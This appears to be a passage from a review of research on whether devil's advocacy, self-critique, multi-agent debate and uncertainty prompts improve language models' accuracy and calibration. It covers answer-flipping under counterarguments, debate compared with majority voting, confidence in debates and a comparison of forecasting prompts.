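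Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy stress the benefit for small models. The average gain over the control was 3.2 points for models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, 2.7 for medium-sized models and 1.0 for the two largest. They suggest that large models gain less because they can write a convincing argument for a wrong option, making the right one harder to identify. That is plausible, but the study tested only two large models, and the averages combine accuracy with other scores, including measures of social bias.

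### How often a wrong argument wins

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, measured how often a counterargument makes a model abandon a right answer. They used seven models and 2,052 MMLU questions, spread evenly over the 57 subjects. The test had two stages:

1. The model wrote an argument of one, three, five or ten sentences for each wrong option. It refused about 13% of these requests on average.
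2. In a new session, the same model answered the question. If the answer was right, the researchers showed it one of the arguments, introduced by "However, this reasoning supports another choice as correct", and asked the question again.

No user expressed an opinion, so the model had less reason to give in out of politeness. Each model faced arguments it had written itself in an earlier session. The two conditions differed only in whether the prompt included this fact, which it did in half of the tests.

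| Model | Right answers abandoned, argument without a label | Right answers abandoned, argument labelled as the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

The label increased the share of right answers that each model lost, by 7.1 points on average. The length of the argument made almost no difference on average. The models lost 48.4% of their right answers after one-sentence arguments and 50.2% after ten-sentence arguments. But the two smaller Qwen models changed their answers about 10 points more often after the longest arguments than after the shortest.

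The subject of the question mattered much more. Averaged over models and conditions, the models abandoned 20.9% of their correct answers in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in moral disputes. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that a model can verify the single answer to a mathematics problem, while plausible arguments for other answers are easier to construct in ethics or law. The models were also more likely to abandon answers that they had initially hedged.

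In a further test, ten-sentence arguments written by other models were about as persuasive as the models' own (48.6% against 50.2%). How easily the challenged model gave in explained 76.7% of the variation in the results, and which model wrote the argument explained 12.0%. For each question, the researchers picked the argument that had swayed the most models. GPT-5.1 wrote 24.4% of these, the largest share, although it was itself hard to sway. This fits the idea that capable models write more persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

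The study doesn't show whether counterarguments raise or lower accuracy overall. The researchers tested only correct answers and argued only for wrong options, so they measured w but not r. They also switched off the models' reasoning modes, and a model that can reason before replying may find the flaw in a bad argument more often.

Even so, the formula shows how much these rates could lower accuracy. GPT-5.1 got about 89% of the questions right at first. If it abandoned 23.4% of those answers, it would lose about 21 points, while correcting every one of its mistakes would gain only 11. A devil's advocacy prompt that made it abandon correct answers at the same rate would therefore lower its accuracy on MMLU, however many wrong answers it fixed. An ordinary self-critique may lead the model to abandon fewer correct answers, since it chooses its own objection and doesn't have to defend all three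 wrong options in turn.

### A rebuttal compared with a side-by-side judgment

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured both rates. They gave eight models questions from five sets, collected cases where two models disagreed, and challenged one model with the other's answer. They chose the cases so that the challenged model had been right about half the time. Whenever it had been wrong, the other model's answer was right.

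Some tests presented the opposing answer as a user's reply to the model's answer, with or without supporting reasoning. In another, the model saw both answers in a single prompt and chose the more accurate one.

| How the model met the opposing answer | Wrong answers corrected (r) | Right answers abandoned (w) | Change in accuracy from 50% | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side with its own answer | 55.7% | 31.1% | +12.3 points | 64% |
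| User's reply with full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | +10.6 points | 60% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 64.5% | 42.5% | +11.0 points | 60% |
| "The answer should be C." | 92.9% | 75.7% | +8.6 points | 55% |

*The first two columns are averages over the eight models. The last two follow from the formula.*

The side-by-side judgment corrected fewer wrong answers than the full rebuttal, but it did better overall because the models abandoned far fewer right ones. Although it contained no reasoning, the flat assertion "The answer should be C" persuaded the models most often and helped them least. GPT-4o mini was an exception, since it switched more often when it judged the answers side by side.

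Kim and Khashabi summarise each method with a "correction rate", r minus w, and describe side-by-side judgment's 24.6% as a net gain in accuracy. But r is a share of the wrong answers and w is a share of the right ones, so the difference between them isn't a change in accuracy. When half of the first answers are right, side-by-side judgment raises accuracy by half that difference, or 12.3 points, and its advantage over the full rebuttal is less than two points.

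The starting accuracy matters more than the choice between these methods. If the models had been right in 80% of the disagreements, the same rates would have lowered their accuracy by about 14 points with side-by-side judgment and 23 with the full rebuttal. Self-critique also lacks an advantage that Kim and Khashabi built into their test. A model that argues against its own wrong answer may argue for another wrong answer, so it would probably correct fewer mistakes.

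### Labels, balance and outside checks

The easiest detail to change is who the argument appears to come from. Models gave up more correct answers when the prompt presented a counterargument as their own earlier work, and most models also gave up more when it came as a user's reply than when it was one of two options. A self-critique appears in the model's own reply, directly after the answer it attacks, and models tend to state more confidence in text that appears as their own. To remove these cues, a developer can copy the answer and the objection into a new session, without saying who wrote them, and ask which is better supported.

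For that comparison to be fair, the model also needs to argue for its first answer. A prompt that asks only for objections adds material against the original answer, however strong that answer was. But balance alone doesn't make answers better, since arguing for every option has helped about as often as it has hurt.

Neither change gives the model any new evidence about which argument is true. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a calculator, a program that runs the model's code, or a reliable reference work. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of the research, finds that self-correction can work in tasks with reliable external feedback, and that it can also work after large-scale additional training. In the example about Rome and New York, an atlas is enough to reject the objection about cold winters. No source can settle a forecast until the outcome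 is known.

A developer without an outside check can still keep the first answer and treat a changed answer as a warning. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo the MMLU questions again, replacing its first answers with the new ones lowered accuracy by two points. But at least 44% of the answers it changed had been wrong, compared with 16% of all its first answers. Treating changed answers as low confidence and unchanged answers as high confidence gives an AUROC of at least 0.69. This prompt only repeated the question, however, and a harsh critique may make the warning unreliable. When the critique prompt pushed Llama 3 8B to find errors in its MMLU answers, the model changed 28.9% of its right answers and corrected only 26.0% of its wrong ones.

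## Debates in which models are assigned opposing sides

A model that argues against its own answer has to defend the answer, attack it and decide which side is stronger, usually in one conversation. A debate divides these tasks among several copies of a model, or among different models. Each debater runs in its own session, so it forms its first answer without seeing the others' answers.

### Debaters with and without a fixed side

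Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Each debater answers the question alone.
2. In the next round, each debater sees the question again with the previous round's replies, and answers again. All debaters write at the same time, so none sees another's current reply.
3. After a set number of rounds, a program counts the final answers and takes the most common one.

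In some versions, each debater sees only a few of the other replies, or a central debater merges all the replies. None of these versions assigns sides. Each debater starts with its own answer and may abandon it, so if they all start with the same answer, such as New York, none of them has to argue for an alternative such as Rome.

Assigning stances in advance guarantees that every answer option has a defender. In *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) told one debater to explain why the first option was right, another to explain why the second was right, and so on. A critic then attacked each explanation, and the debater had to refute the attack. Another model session acted as judge, reading all the exchanges and choosing an answer. Here are the results for GPT-3.5 on two of the paper's question sets.

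| Method | Reading questions | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, step by step | 78.3% | 74.7% |
| Vote over repeated answers | 80.7% | 77.3% |
| Ordinary debate | 79.3% | 77.0% |
| Preset stances, explanations sent straight to the judge | 76.3% | 75.0% |
| Preset stances with attacks and replies | 82.7% | 79.3% |

Preset stances did best, but they beat the vote by only six questions on each 300-question set. They also require more replies. For a question with five options, even one round takes 16 (an explanation, an attack and a defence for each option, then the verdict), compared with seven for the vote as Fang and colleagues describe it.

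In the fourth row, giving the judge an explanation for every option was no better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which fits the mixed results of arguing every option in a single reply. Results improved only when a critic attacked the explanations. On a set of true-or-false claims, debaters often gave way to the critic even though they were told to hold firm. Those defending the wrong answer gave way in about 34% of cases, roughly 10 percentage points more often than those defending the right one.

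Nemeth found that assigned dissent works worse than sincere dissent in groups of people. In this study, debates with assigned sides beat ordinary debates on all five question sets, by 2 to 4 points. But the ordinary debates had no critic, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of assigning sides. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) includes a looser prompt that gives the debater an answer to defend but also tells it to adopt its opponent's valid points.

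### Argument or extra samples?

Five debaters who each give an initial answer and then argue for two rounds write 15 replies, so any gain over a single answer might come from having more answers to count. Choi and colleagues tested this by taking a majority vote over five answers given before any debate. They compared it with nine kinds of debate, which differed in the number of rounds and in who saw whose replies.

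| Average accuracy over seven question sets | One answer | Best of nine debates | Vote over five first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Voting was more accurate than debate and used a third as many replies. For Qwen, the whole gap comes from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six datasets, voting averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. For Llama, voting still leads by about two points when arithmetic is excluded. Adding more rounds of debate didn't help either model. When every Qwen debater saw every reply, average accuracy was 73.8% after two rounds and 70.5% after five.

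Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which a debater treats each answer it reads as one more vote. Suppose a debater starts with ten votes, six for Rome and four for New York, so it answers Rome with a probability of 60%. It then reads five answers from debaters with the same belief. On average, three of them are Rome, which brings the total to nine votes out of 15, still 60%. If all five are Rome, the probability rises to 73%, and if only one is, it falls to 47%, but these changes cancel out on average.

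In general, if a of a debater's s votes are for the right answer, and c of the n answers it reads are right, then

new belief = (a + c) / (s + n)

When the other debaters are on average as likely to be right as this one, the expected value of c is n × a/s, so the expected new belief is a/s, the same as the old one. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale.

Voting does better because independent errors partly cancel. If five debaters each have a 60% chance of being right and don't influence each other, the majority is right 68% of the time. A debate that brings all five into agreement but leaves each debater's chance at 60% removes this benefit, because the final vote is then also right only 60% of the time.

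The proof assumes that debaters count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so it doesn't show that arguing is useless. Whether real models behave this way has to be tested. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the average debater's accuracy stayed nearly the same from round to round, as the theory predicts.

They also tried to steer the debates towards correct answers. When they locked in every right answer as soon as a debater gave it, Qwen's average after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%, but this requires knowing the answers. For a method that could be used without them, they told debaters to keep an answer that matched the majority, or sometimes to adopt the majority's answer. This raised the average to 76.3% at best, still slightly below the plain vote.

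### When debate adds something

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares this theory with another from 2025, which proves that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. The two theories are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof that voting can lock in a wrong answer when the models' errors are strongly correlated.

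A debate can beat the vote only if it finds right answers that the vote misses. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, split the difference in accuracy into three parts:

gain over the vote = hR + mI − vL

Here h is the share of questions on which at least one debater starts with the right answer but the vote is wrong, and R is the fraction of these that the debate corrects. No debater starts with the right answer on a share m of the questions, and the debate still reaches it on a fraction I of these. The vote is already right on a share v, and the debate changes a fraction L of these answers to wrong ones.

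One test used four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B, selected to complement one another. At least one debater started with the right answer on 84% of the questions, but their vote was right on only 72.3%, so h, the difference, was 11.7 percentage points. After five rounds, the vote had risen to 76.3%, but the share of questions on which any debater was right had fallen to the same figure. Some correct minority answers had won the vote, while others were no longer held by any debater.

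Zhao and colleagues also compared ordinary debate among four debaters with a vote over 20 answers, which used a similar amount of computation. Average accuracy was higher with debate than with the vote, at 74.8% versus 71.6% for Qwen3-4B and 60.1% versus 58.2% for OLMo 3 7B. Most of Qwen's gain comes from 60 moral questions, on which accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. Its average gain over the other seven columns of results is 0.8 points.

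A further test gives better evidence that the debaters were responding to reasons as well as counting votes. Zhao and colleagues showed a model another debater's reasoning with every mention of the answer removed. Correct reasoning moved the model towards the right answer more than wrong reasoning of the same length did, for both models and on both question sets. However, the researchers warn that their results don't show that debate is generally better than voting.

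Stated confidence might help debaters recognise a good minority answer. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this together with a second idea, drawing ten initial answers and starting the debate from the five that differed most from one another.

| Average accuracy over six question sets | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
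| Majority vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate from varied first answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| The same, after training to pick the best answer | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| The same, after training to state and use confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

*Averages calculated from the published results.*

With varied first answers, debate did as well as the vote, though it had ten first answers to draw on. Training on confidence added another one or two points. It also did better than training to pick the best answer, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

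Zhu and colleagues prove that sharing confidence improves the average debater if more confident answers are more often right. Without training, small models' confidence often discriminates poorly between right and wrong answers, so adding "state your confidence" to the debaters' prompts would probably help less than training. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) also relies on training, but uses it to make a debater's private criticism of the arguments more accurate.

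Prompts can address a different problem, debaters copying each other's mistakes. Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) found in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* that debaters often dropped a right answer for a confident wrong one, much as models give up right answers after a single counterargument. With three copies of a very small Qwen model, this happened in 28% of debates.

Srivastava and colleagues' remedy includes a devil's advocacy prompt. Each debater has to say why its own answer could be wrong, name a flaw in the reasoning of two others, and add a new step of reasoning if it changes its answer. They report less copying and better accuracy. They compared it only with a single model and an ordinary debate, so it is unclear whether the prompt would be more accurate than a vote.

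### Both sides expect to win

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) found that models became more confident as they debated, although meeting good objections could have improved their calibration by making them less sure. Ten models argued assigned sides of six policy motions, such as whether professors should campaign publicly on issues in their field. Each condition had 60 debates, and each side wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After every speech, the model privately gave its probability of winning as a bet from 0 to 100.

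| Condition | Opening | Closing | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 10.3 points |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 11.1 points |
| Two copies, told that each has exactly a 50% chance | 50.0% | 57.1% | 7.1 points |
| Two copies, told their opponent is highly skilled | 63.9% | 70.6% | 6.7 points |
| Two copies, told to consider how the opponent could win | 67.0% | 70.1% | 3.1 points |

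In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended more than 75% confident that they would win. Only one side can win, so both estimates can't be right. The models gave each estimate just after writing their own speech and before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round. That might explain some of the excess confidence, but a model that allowed for the unseen speech would not keep growing more confident.

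The last row of the table shows the results of a devil's advocacy prompt, which Prasad and Nguyen call self-red-teaming. It told each model to think through why it would win, but also to "explicitly consider why your opponent could win". The usual rise of 10 or 11 points shrank to about 3, and for nine of the ten models the rise was smaller or became a fall. A second version, based on taking other people's perspectives, limited the rise to 5.7 points.

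The prompt slowed the rise in confidence, but the models were still overconfident. Their opening confidence was three points higher than in ordinary debates between copies, and their closing confidence was still 20 points above the 50% that two equal opponents should average. Models told explicitly that their chance of winning was 50% ended closer to that figure, although their confidence rose more during the debate.

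These numbers measure coherence, meaning whether the two sides' probabilities are consistent with each other. Exactly one side wins each debate, so the two probabilities should add up to 100% and average 50%, whoever wins. An average of 83.3% is therefore about 33 percentage points too high.

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC can't be calculated without knowing which side won each debate. Prasad and Nguyen tried using a jury of six AI judges to decide, but the judges were unanimous in only 38.3% of the debates and favoured the side opposing the motion 71.7% of the time, so the researchers didn't base their main findings on the verdicts. Even a reliable verdict would only show which side argued better, because a policy motion has no established correct answer.

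Like calibration, coherence doesn't require discrimination, since two models that always say 50% are perfectly coherent. The self-red-teaming result is evidence that considering the opponent's case limits a model's confidence in its own performance. The experiment did not test whether the same prompt would lower confidence more on wrong factual answers than on right ones.

### What a separate judge gains

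In some debates, a separate judge with no answer of its own to defend chooses between the two sides. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge hadn't read the story and saw only the arguments, with marks on the quotations that a program had checked against the text. In a comparison setup, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

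| Accuracy of the judge | No help | One adviser | Two opposing debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Human judges were also better calibrated after a debate than after hearing one adviser. When Khan and colleagues made the speakers more persuasive, model judges became less accurate with one adviser but more accurate with two debaters, because persuasiveness helped the debater defending the right answer more than the opponent.

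Much of this gain probably comes from the quotations, which gave judges facts they could not otherwise learn. A model arguing with itself supplies no such facts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that earlier work in mathematics, coding and logic found debate had a smaller advantage over a single adviser.

In newer studies, debate helps human judges more than it helps models. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI systems. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but stayed about the same with a single AI adviser (61.4% before and 60.0% after). The single adviser also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

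Debate had mixed effects on model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%. The gain was barely statistically significant and the loss narrowly missed significance, so a developer would have to test the particular judge before relying on either effect.

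## Many prompts compared in one test: forecasting

Most studies of devil's advocacy and uncertainty prompts test only a few prompts, each on its own models and questions, so the prompts are hard to rank. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares 38 prompts in one test of forecasting events, such as whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of 2024. Some prompts had the model argue both sides, some dealt with uncertainty, and some changed little except style.

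### Why forecasts make a good test

The models' training text ended in July 2024 or earlier, and the outcomes became known in December 2024, so no model could have memorized an answer. Forecasts also avoid most grading problems. Every question had a yes-or-no outcome, and the model gave only the probability of yes, so hedged wording could not affect the grade.

The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score. They describe a lower score as greater accuracy, but a prompt could lower the score by improving either calibration or discrimination.

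The 100 questions came from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test, and some were close to coin flips. One was whether a French weather station would be warmer on 15 December than on 8 December. Arguing both sides of such a question is unlikely to help. The models also received only the question, without any news, so any objection had to come from their training data.

### Thirty-seven prompts against one control

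The control prompt was a request for a probability between 0% and 100% in a fixed format, and the other 37 prompts added to it or changed it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B answered every question once under each prompt, which left about 14,800 forecasts after refusals. Because the control already includes a request for a number, the study can't show whether that request helps.

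The researchers took each forecast's Brier score and subtracted the score that the same model got on the same question with the control prompt. They then fitted a preregistered mixed model, which estimates each prompt's average effect while allowing for differences between questions and between language models. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false positives among the statistically significant results.

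| Type of prompt | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Argue both sides or criticise | Pros and cons −0.009; premortem −0.008; self-critique −0.004; simulated debate −0.003 |
| Consider uncertainty | Give a range first −0.006; list three sources of uncertainty −0.005; permission to decline 0.000; warning against overconfidence 0.000 |
| Change the style or offer an incentive | "Take a deep breath" −0.005; expert forecaster persona −0.001; emotional appeal +0.004; tip +0.006 |
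| Repeat or rephrase the question | Rephrase −0.008; repeat in the reply −0.006; read twice −0.005 |
| Reason in another way | "Out of 100 similar cases" −0.014; start from past frequency −0.011; step by step −0.011; Bayesian reasoning +0.030* |
| Propose five answers and select one | +0.033* |

*Asterisks mark reliable differences from the control. The table shows 20 of the 37 prompts.*

The premortem prompt told the model to imagine that a year had passed and the event had happened, then to imagine that the event had not happened, and to explain each outcome. The self-critique prompt told it to review its reasoning for mistakes and revise its answer.

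Only two prompts differed reliably from the control, and both made forecasts worse. The prompts that argue both sides seemed to help slightly, but no more than other small changes to the prompt. Pros and cons did no better than plain step-by-step reasoning, the premortem no better than rephrasing the question, and self-critique no better than "Take a deep breath." So even if these small gains are real, the arguing probably didn't cause them.

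Schoenegger and colleagues slightly overstate how weak the evidence for the small gains is. The test statistic for the "100 similar cases" prompt, −2.56, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.010, or 0.128 after correction. They list 0.128 as the uncorrected value and 0.774 as the corrected one, so they appear to have applied the correction twice. Even with a single correction, no prompt is reliably better than the control.

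A simpler preregistered analysis, which only averages the differences, gives estimates about 0.005 lower for nearly every prompt. In that analysis, three prompts did beat the control after correction: "100 similar cases", starting from past frequency, and stating a general principle first. None of the three is a devil's advocacy or uncertainty prompt.

### Why two prompts did harm

Both harmful prompts moved forecasts further from 50%. The average distance was 13.4 points with the control, 17.5 with the five candidate answers and 19.9 with Bayesian reasoning. The greater distance alone can't explain the harm, because step-by-step reasoning also raised it, to 17.2 points, without making forecasts worse.

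The Brier score can be split to show the difference. If d is a forecast's distance from 50%, written as a fraction, a forecast on the right side of 50% scores (0.5 − d)² and one on the wrong side scores (0.5 + d)². Averaged over many forecasts,

Brier score = 0.25 + average of d² − average of signed d

where signed d is positive for forecasts on the right side and negative for those on the wrong side. The average of d² is the cost of boldness, and the average of signed d is the reward for leaning the right way. The paper's published averages and standard deviations are enough for a rough estimate of how each part changed.

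| Change from the control | Cost of boldness | Reward for direction | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.027 | +0.002 | +0.025 |
| Five candidates, select one | +0.015 | −0.013 | +0.028 |
| Step by step | +0.017 | +0.033 | −0.016 |
| Self-critique | +0.018 | +0.027 | −0.009 |
| Pros and cons | +0.003 | +0.017 | −0.014 |
| Simulated debate | −0.005 | +0.003 | −0.008 |

*Calculated from the published results, using the simpler analysis for the Brier scores.*

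The Bayesian prompt made the models' forecasts more extreme but barely more likely to lean toward the correct outcome. Under this prompt, the models had to start from a prior probability and update it for each new piece of information, although they had received no new information. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the reasoning behind it.

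*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) includes a forecast that shows how such updating can go wrong. On 1 March 2026, a system running GPT-5 nano estimated the chance that the parent company of Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy before 1 May. In its Bayesian step, it started at 46% and updated on nine pieces of evidence. Several restated the same trouble at other airlines. Two stated that Frontier had not filed by 1 May, a date still two months away. The result was 8%, but without those two items the same arithmetic gives about 83%.

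With the five-candidate prompt, the models also leaned less toward the correct outcome. That prompt instructed them to pick the most promising candidate, whereas the benefit of second guesses in the Basel experiment came from averaging. The small gain from simulated debate could be due to chance. It came mostly from fewer forecasts very far from 50%, although the average distance from 50% was slightly larger than with the control (13.9 points against 13.4).

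### A warning that changed almost nothing

The overconfidence prompt told the models to "be cautious of overconfidence by carefully considering uncertainties". Their forecasts averaged 13.7 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the control, so the warning didn't make them more cautious on average. Individual forecasts also seem to have moved little, since the differences in Brier score between this prompt and the control had a standard deviation of 0.070, the smallest for any of the 37 prompts. SteerConf's mild warning about important decisions had just as little effect on GPT-3.5.

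There was also little overconfidence to remove. A forecaster whose predictions average 13 points from 50%, and are on the correct side only half the time, is overconfident by just 13 points. GPT-4o was overconfident by about 50 points on logic puzzles, and this test can't show how a warning would affect it there.

When given permission to decline, the models withheld about 40% of their forecasts. On the questions they answered, they scored about the same as with the control. The main possible benefit of declining is avoiding forecasts that would have been especially bad, but this comparison doesn't show whether the models did that.

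The prompt offered a tip of $100 for a perfect forecast of 0% or 100%, falling to nothing at 50%. This created an incentive to forecast further from 50%, and the average distance from 50% rose to 16.0 points.

### Combined prompts and early reasoning models

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts on the same 100 questions. They created these by combining prompts that had looked promising in the simpler analysis, using prompt-writing tools from OpenAI and Anthropic, and adapting prompts from earlier research. They also added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini.

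None of the 18 prompts reliably beat the control. The best estimate, −0.009, was for a prompt that combined past frequencies, pros and cons, a premortem and imagined scenarios. A prompt close to Koriat and colleagues' procedure, which asked for reasons for yes and for no and a rating of each reason's strength, had an estimate of +0.004. That prompt also told the model to check whether its first probability was too confident or not confident enough.

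Only one prompt made a reliable difference, and its effect was again harmful. The prompt, written by expert human forecasters, asks for odds, then for new odds under two or three imagined conditions, and then for a final forecast. It raised the Brier score by 0.023. In the simpler analysis, this result was not significant after correction either.

The prompts that seemed to work best in the first study, starting from past frequency and reasoning step by step, had each improved the score by 0.011, but combining them in the second study had no effect. Prompts chosen for their good results usually do worse on new questions, but the second study used the same questions, though it included two more models. Schoenegger and colleagues say the reasoning models gave largely identical results, but they don't report separate prompt effects for them.

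### What the test could have missed

A result of "no reliable difference" can mean that a prompt does nothing or that the test was too small. In the second study, the differences between a prompt and the control had a standard deviation of about 0.13, over some 465 pairs of forecasts. The standard error is therefore

0.13 / √465 ≈ 0.006

A true effect must be at least about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 0.017, for a test at the usual 5% threshold to detect it four times out of five. The test would miss a true improvement of 0.009, the first study's estimate for pros and cons, about two times in three. Correcting for multiple comparisons makes a miss even more likely.

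The pairs are also not fully independent, because several models answered each question. If a prompt leads every model to the same misleading argument, the resulting errors count as several observations but carry little more information than one. With 4.65 forecasts per question and an assumed correlation of 0.3 between them, the variance of the average is about 2.1 times (1 + 3.65 × 0.3) what it would be if the forecasts were independent, which raises the detectable effect from 0.017 to about 0.024. The mixed model accounts for questions on which all prompts did better or worse than the control, but not for questions on which one prompt misled every model.

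In the first study, the 95% range for pros and cons runs from about −0.020 to +0.002. An improvement of 0.020 would matter, since it is about the gap between the best and worst of the four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.208) and Llama 3.1 405B (0.227). So arguing both sides is unlikely to have a large benefit, but it could still have a useful one. Detecting an improvement of 0.009 four times out of five would take about 1,600 independent pairs.

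### Do models know which objections matter?

An objection can improve a forecast only if it concerns something the forecast depends on. Reber and colleagues tested whether models can name such points in advance. They define a crux as a factual question on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion.

One of their prompts is a devil's advocacy prompt. It tells the model to make the strongest case for a high probability, then to "attack every argument you just made", and finally to name the facts on which the two cases differ. Reber and colleagues give no separate result for it, because they pooled its cruxes with those from ten other prompts. The outcome they measured was also neither accuracy nor calibration, but how well the predicted cruxes matched the real ones:

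1. GPT-5.4 read each of 15 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and predicted the cruxes.
2. GPT-5 nano searched the web and forecast each event about 30 times.
3. GPT-5.4 mini compared these forecasts in pairs and extracted the facts on which they disagreed.
4. Another program took 25 cruxes from each list and grouped those that asked about the same fact. The overlap is the share of groups with cruxes from both lists.

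The two lists overlapped by 39.9%. When the researchers shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from, the overlap averaged 70.9%, which is about what they would have seen if the lists had been interchangeable. GPT-5.4 was at a disadvantage because it hadn't seen the search results. For the Frontier question, it predicted general doubts about cash and demand, but the forecasts also differed on the bankruptcy of a rival airline, which appeared in the search results.

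A second test, on 59 college basketball games, removed this disadvantage by giving GPT-5.4 nano the same scouting reports for its predictions as for its forecasts. The overlap was still only 13.4%, compared with 39.2% for shuffled labels. In one of the five prompts, the researchers told the model to attack the consensus prediction, but they pooled those results with the rest here too. For cruxes taken from a single finished forecast, the overlap was 18.8%, much closer to the shuffled level of 25.1%.

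This suggests that an objection written before the model has reasoned may miss the points on which its forecasts vary. Making several forecasts and comparing them is a better way to find those points. But the study counts every crux equally, so the ones the models failed to predict may have had little influence on the probabilities.

### Forecasting with newer models

The models that Schoenegger and colleagues tested are now old, and AI forecasting has improved greatly since. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have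 outstanding forecasting records, using ForecastBench, the test that supplied the 100 questions.

Evidence about prompts for these newer systems is weaker. After its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus asked developers how they had built their forecasting systems and compared the answers with the systems' scores. Among 41 systems, scores had almost no correlation with having the model criticise its own forecasts (−0.07) or with estimating past frequencies (+0.02). Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest correlation (+0.42), followed by checking similar questions or prediction markets (+0.34). None of the 33 features was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

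Developers chose these features, so systems with self-criticism may differ from the others in many other ways. With only 41 systems, the true correlation for self-criticism could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.37 to +0.24.

Metaculus runs 65 systems of its own with a single prompt and has published the version for yes-or-no questions. That version tells the model to describe one scenario that leads to no and one that leads to yes before giving a probability. Because every system gets these two instructions, the rankings compare models but don't show whether the scenarios help. Metaculus could test this on several hundred questions by running the same systems again without the two instructions.
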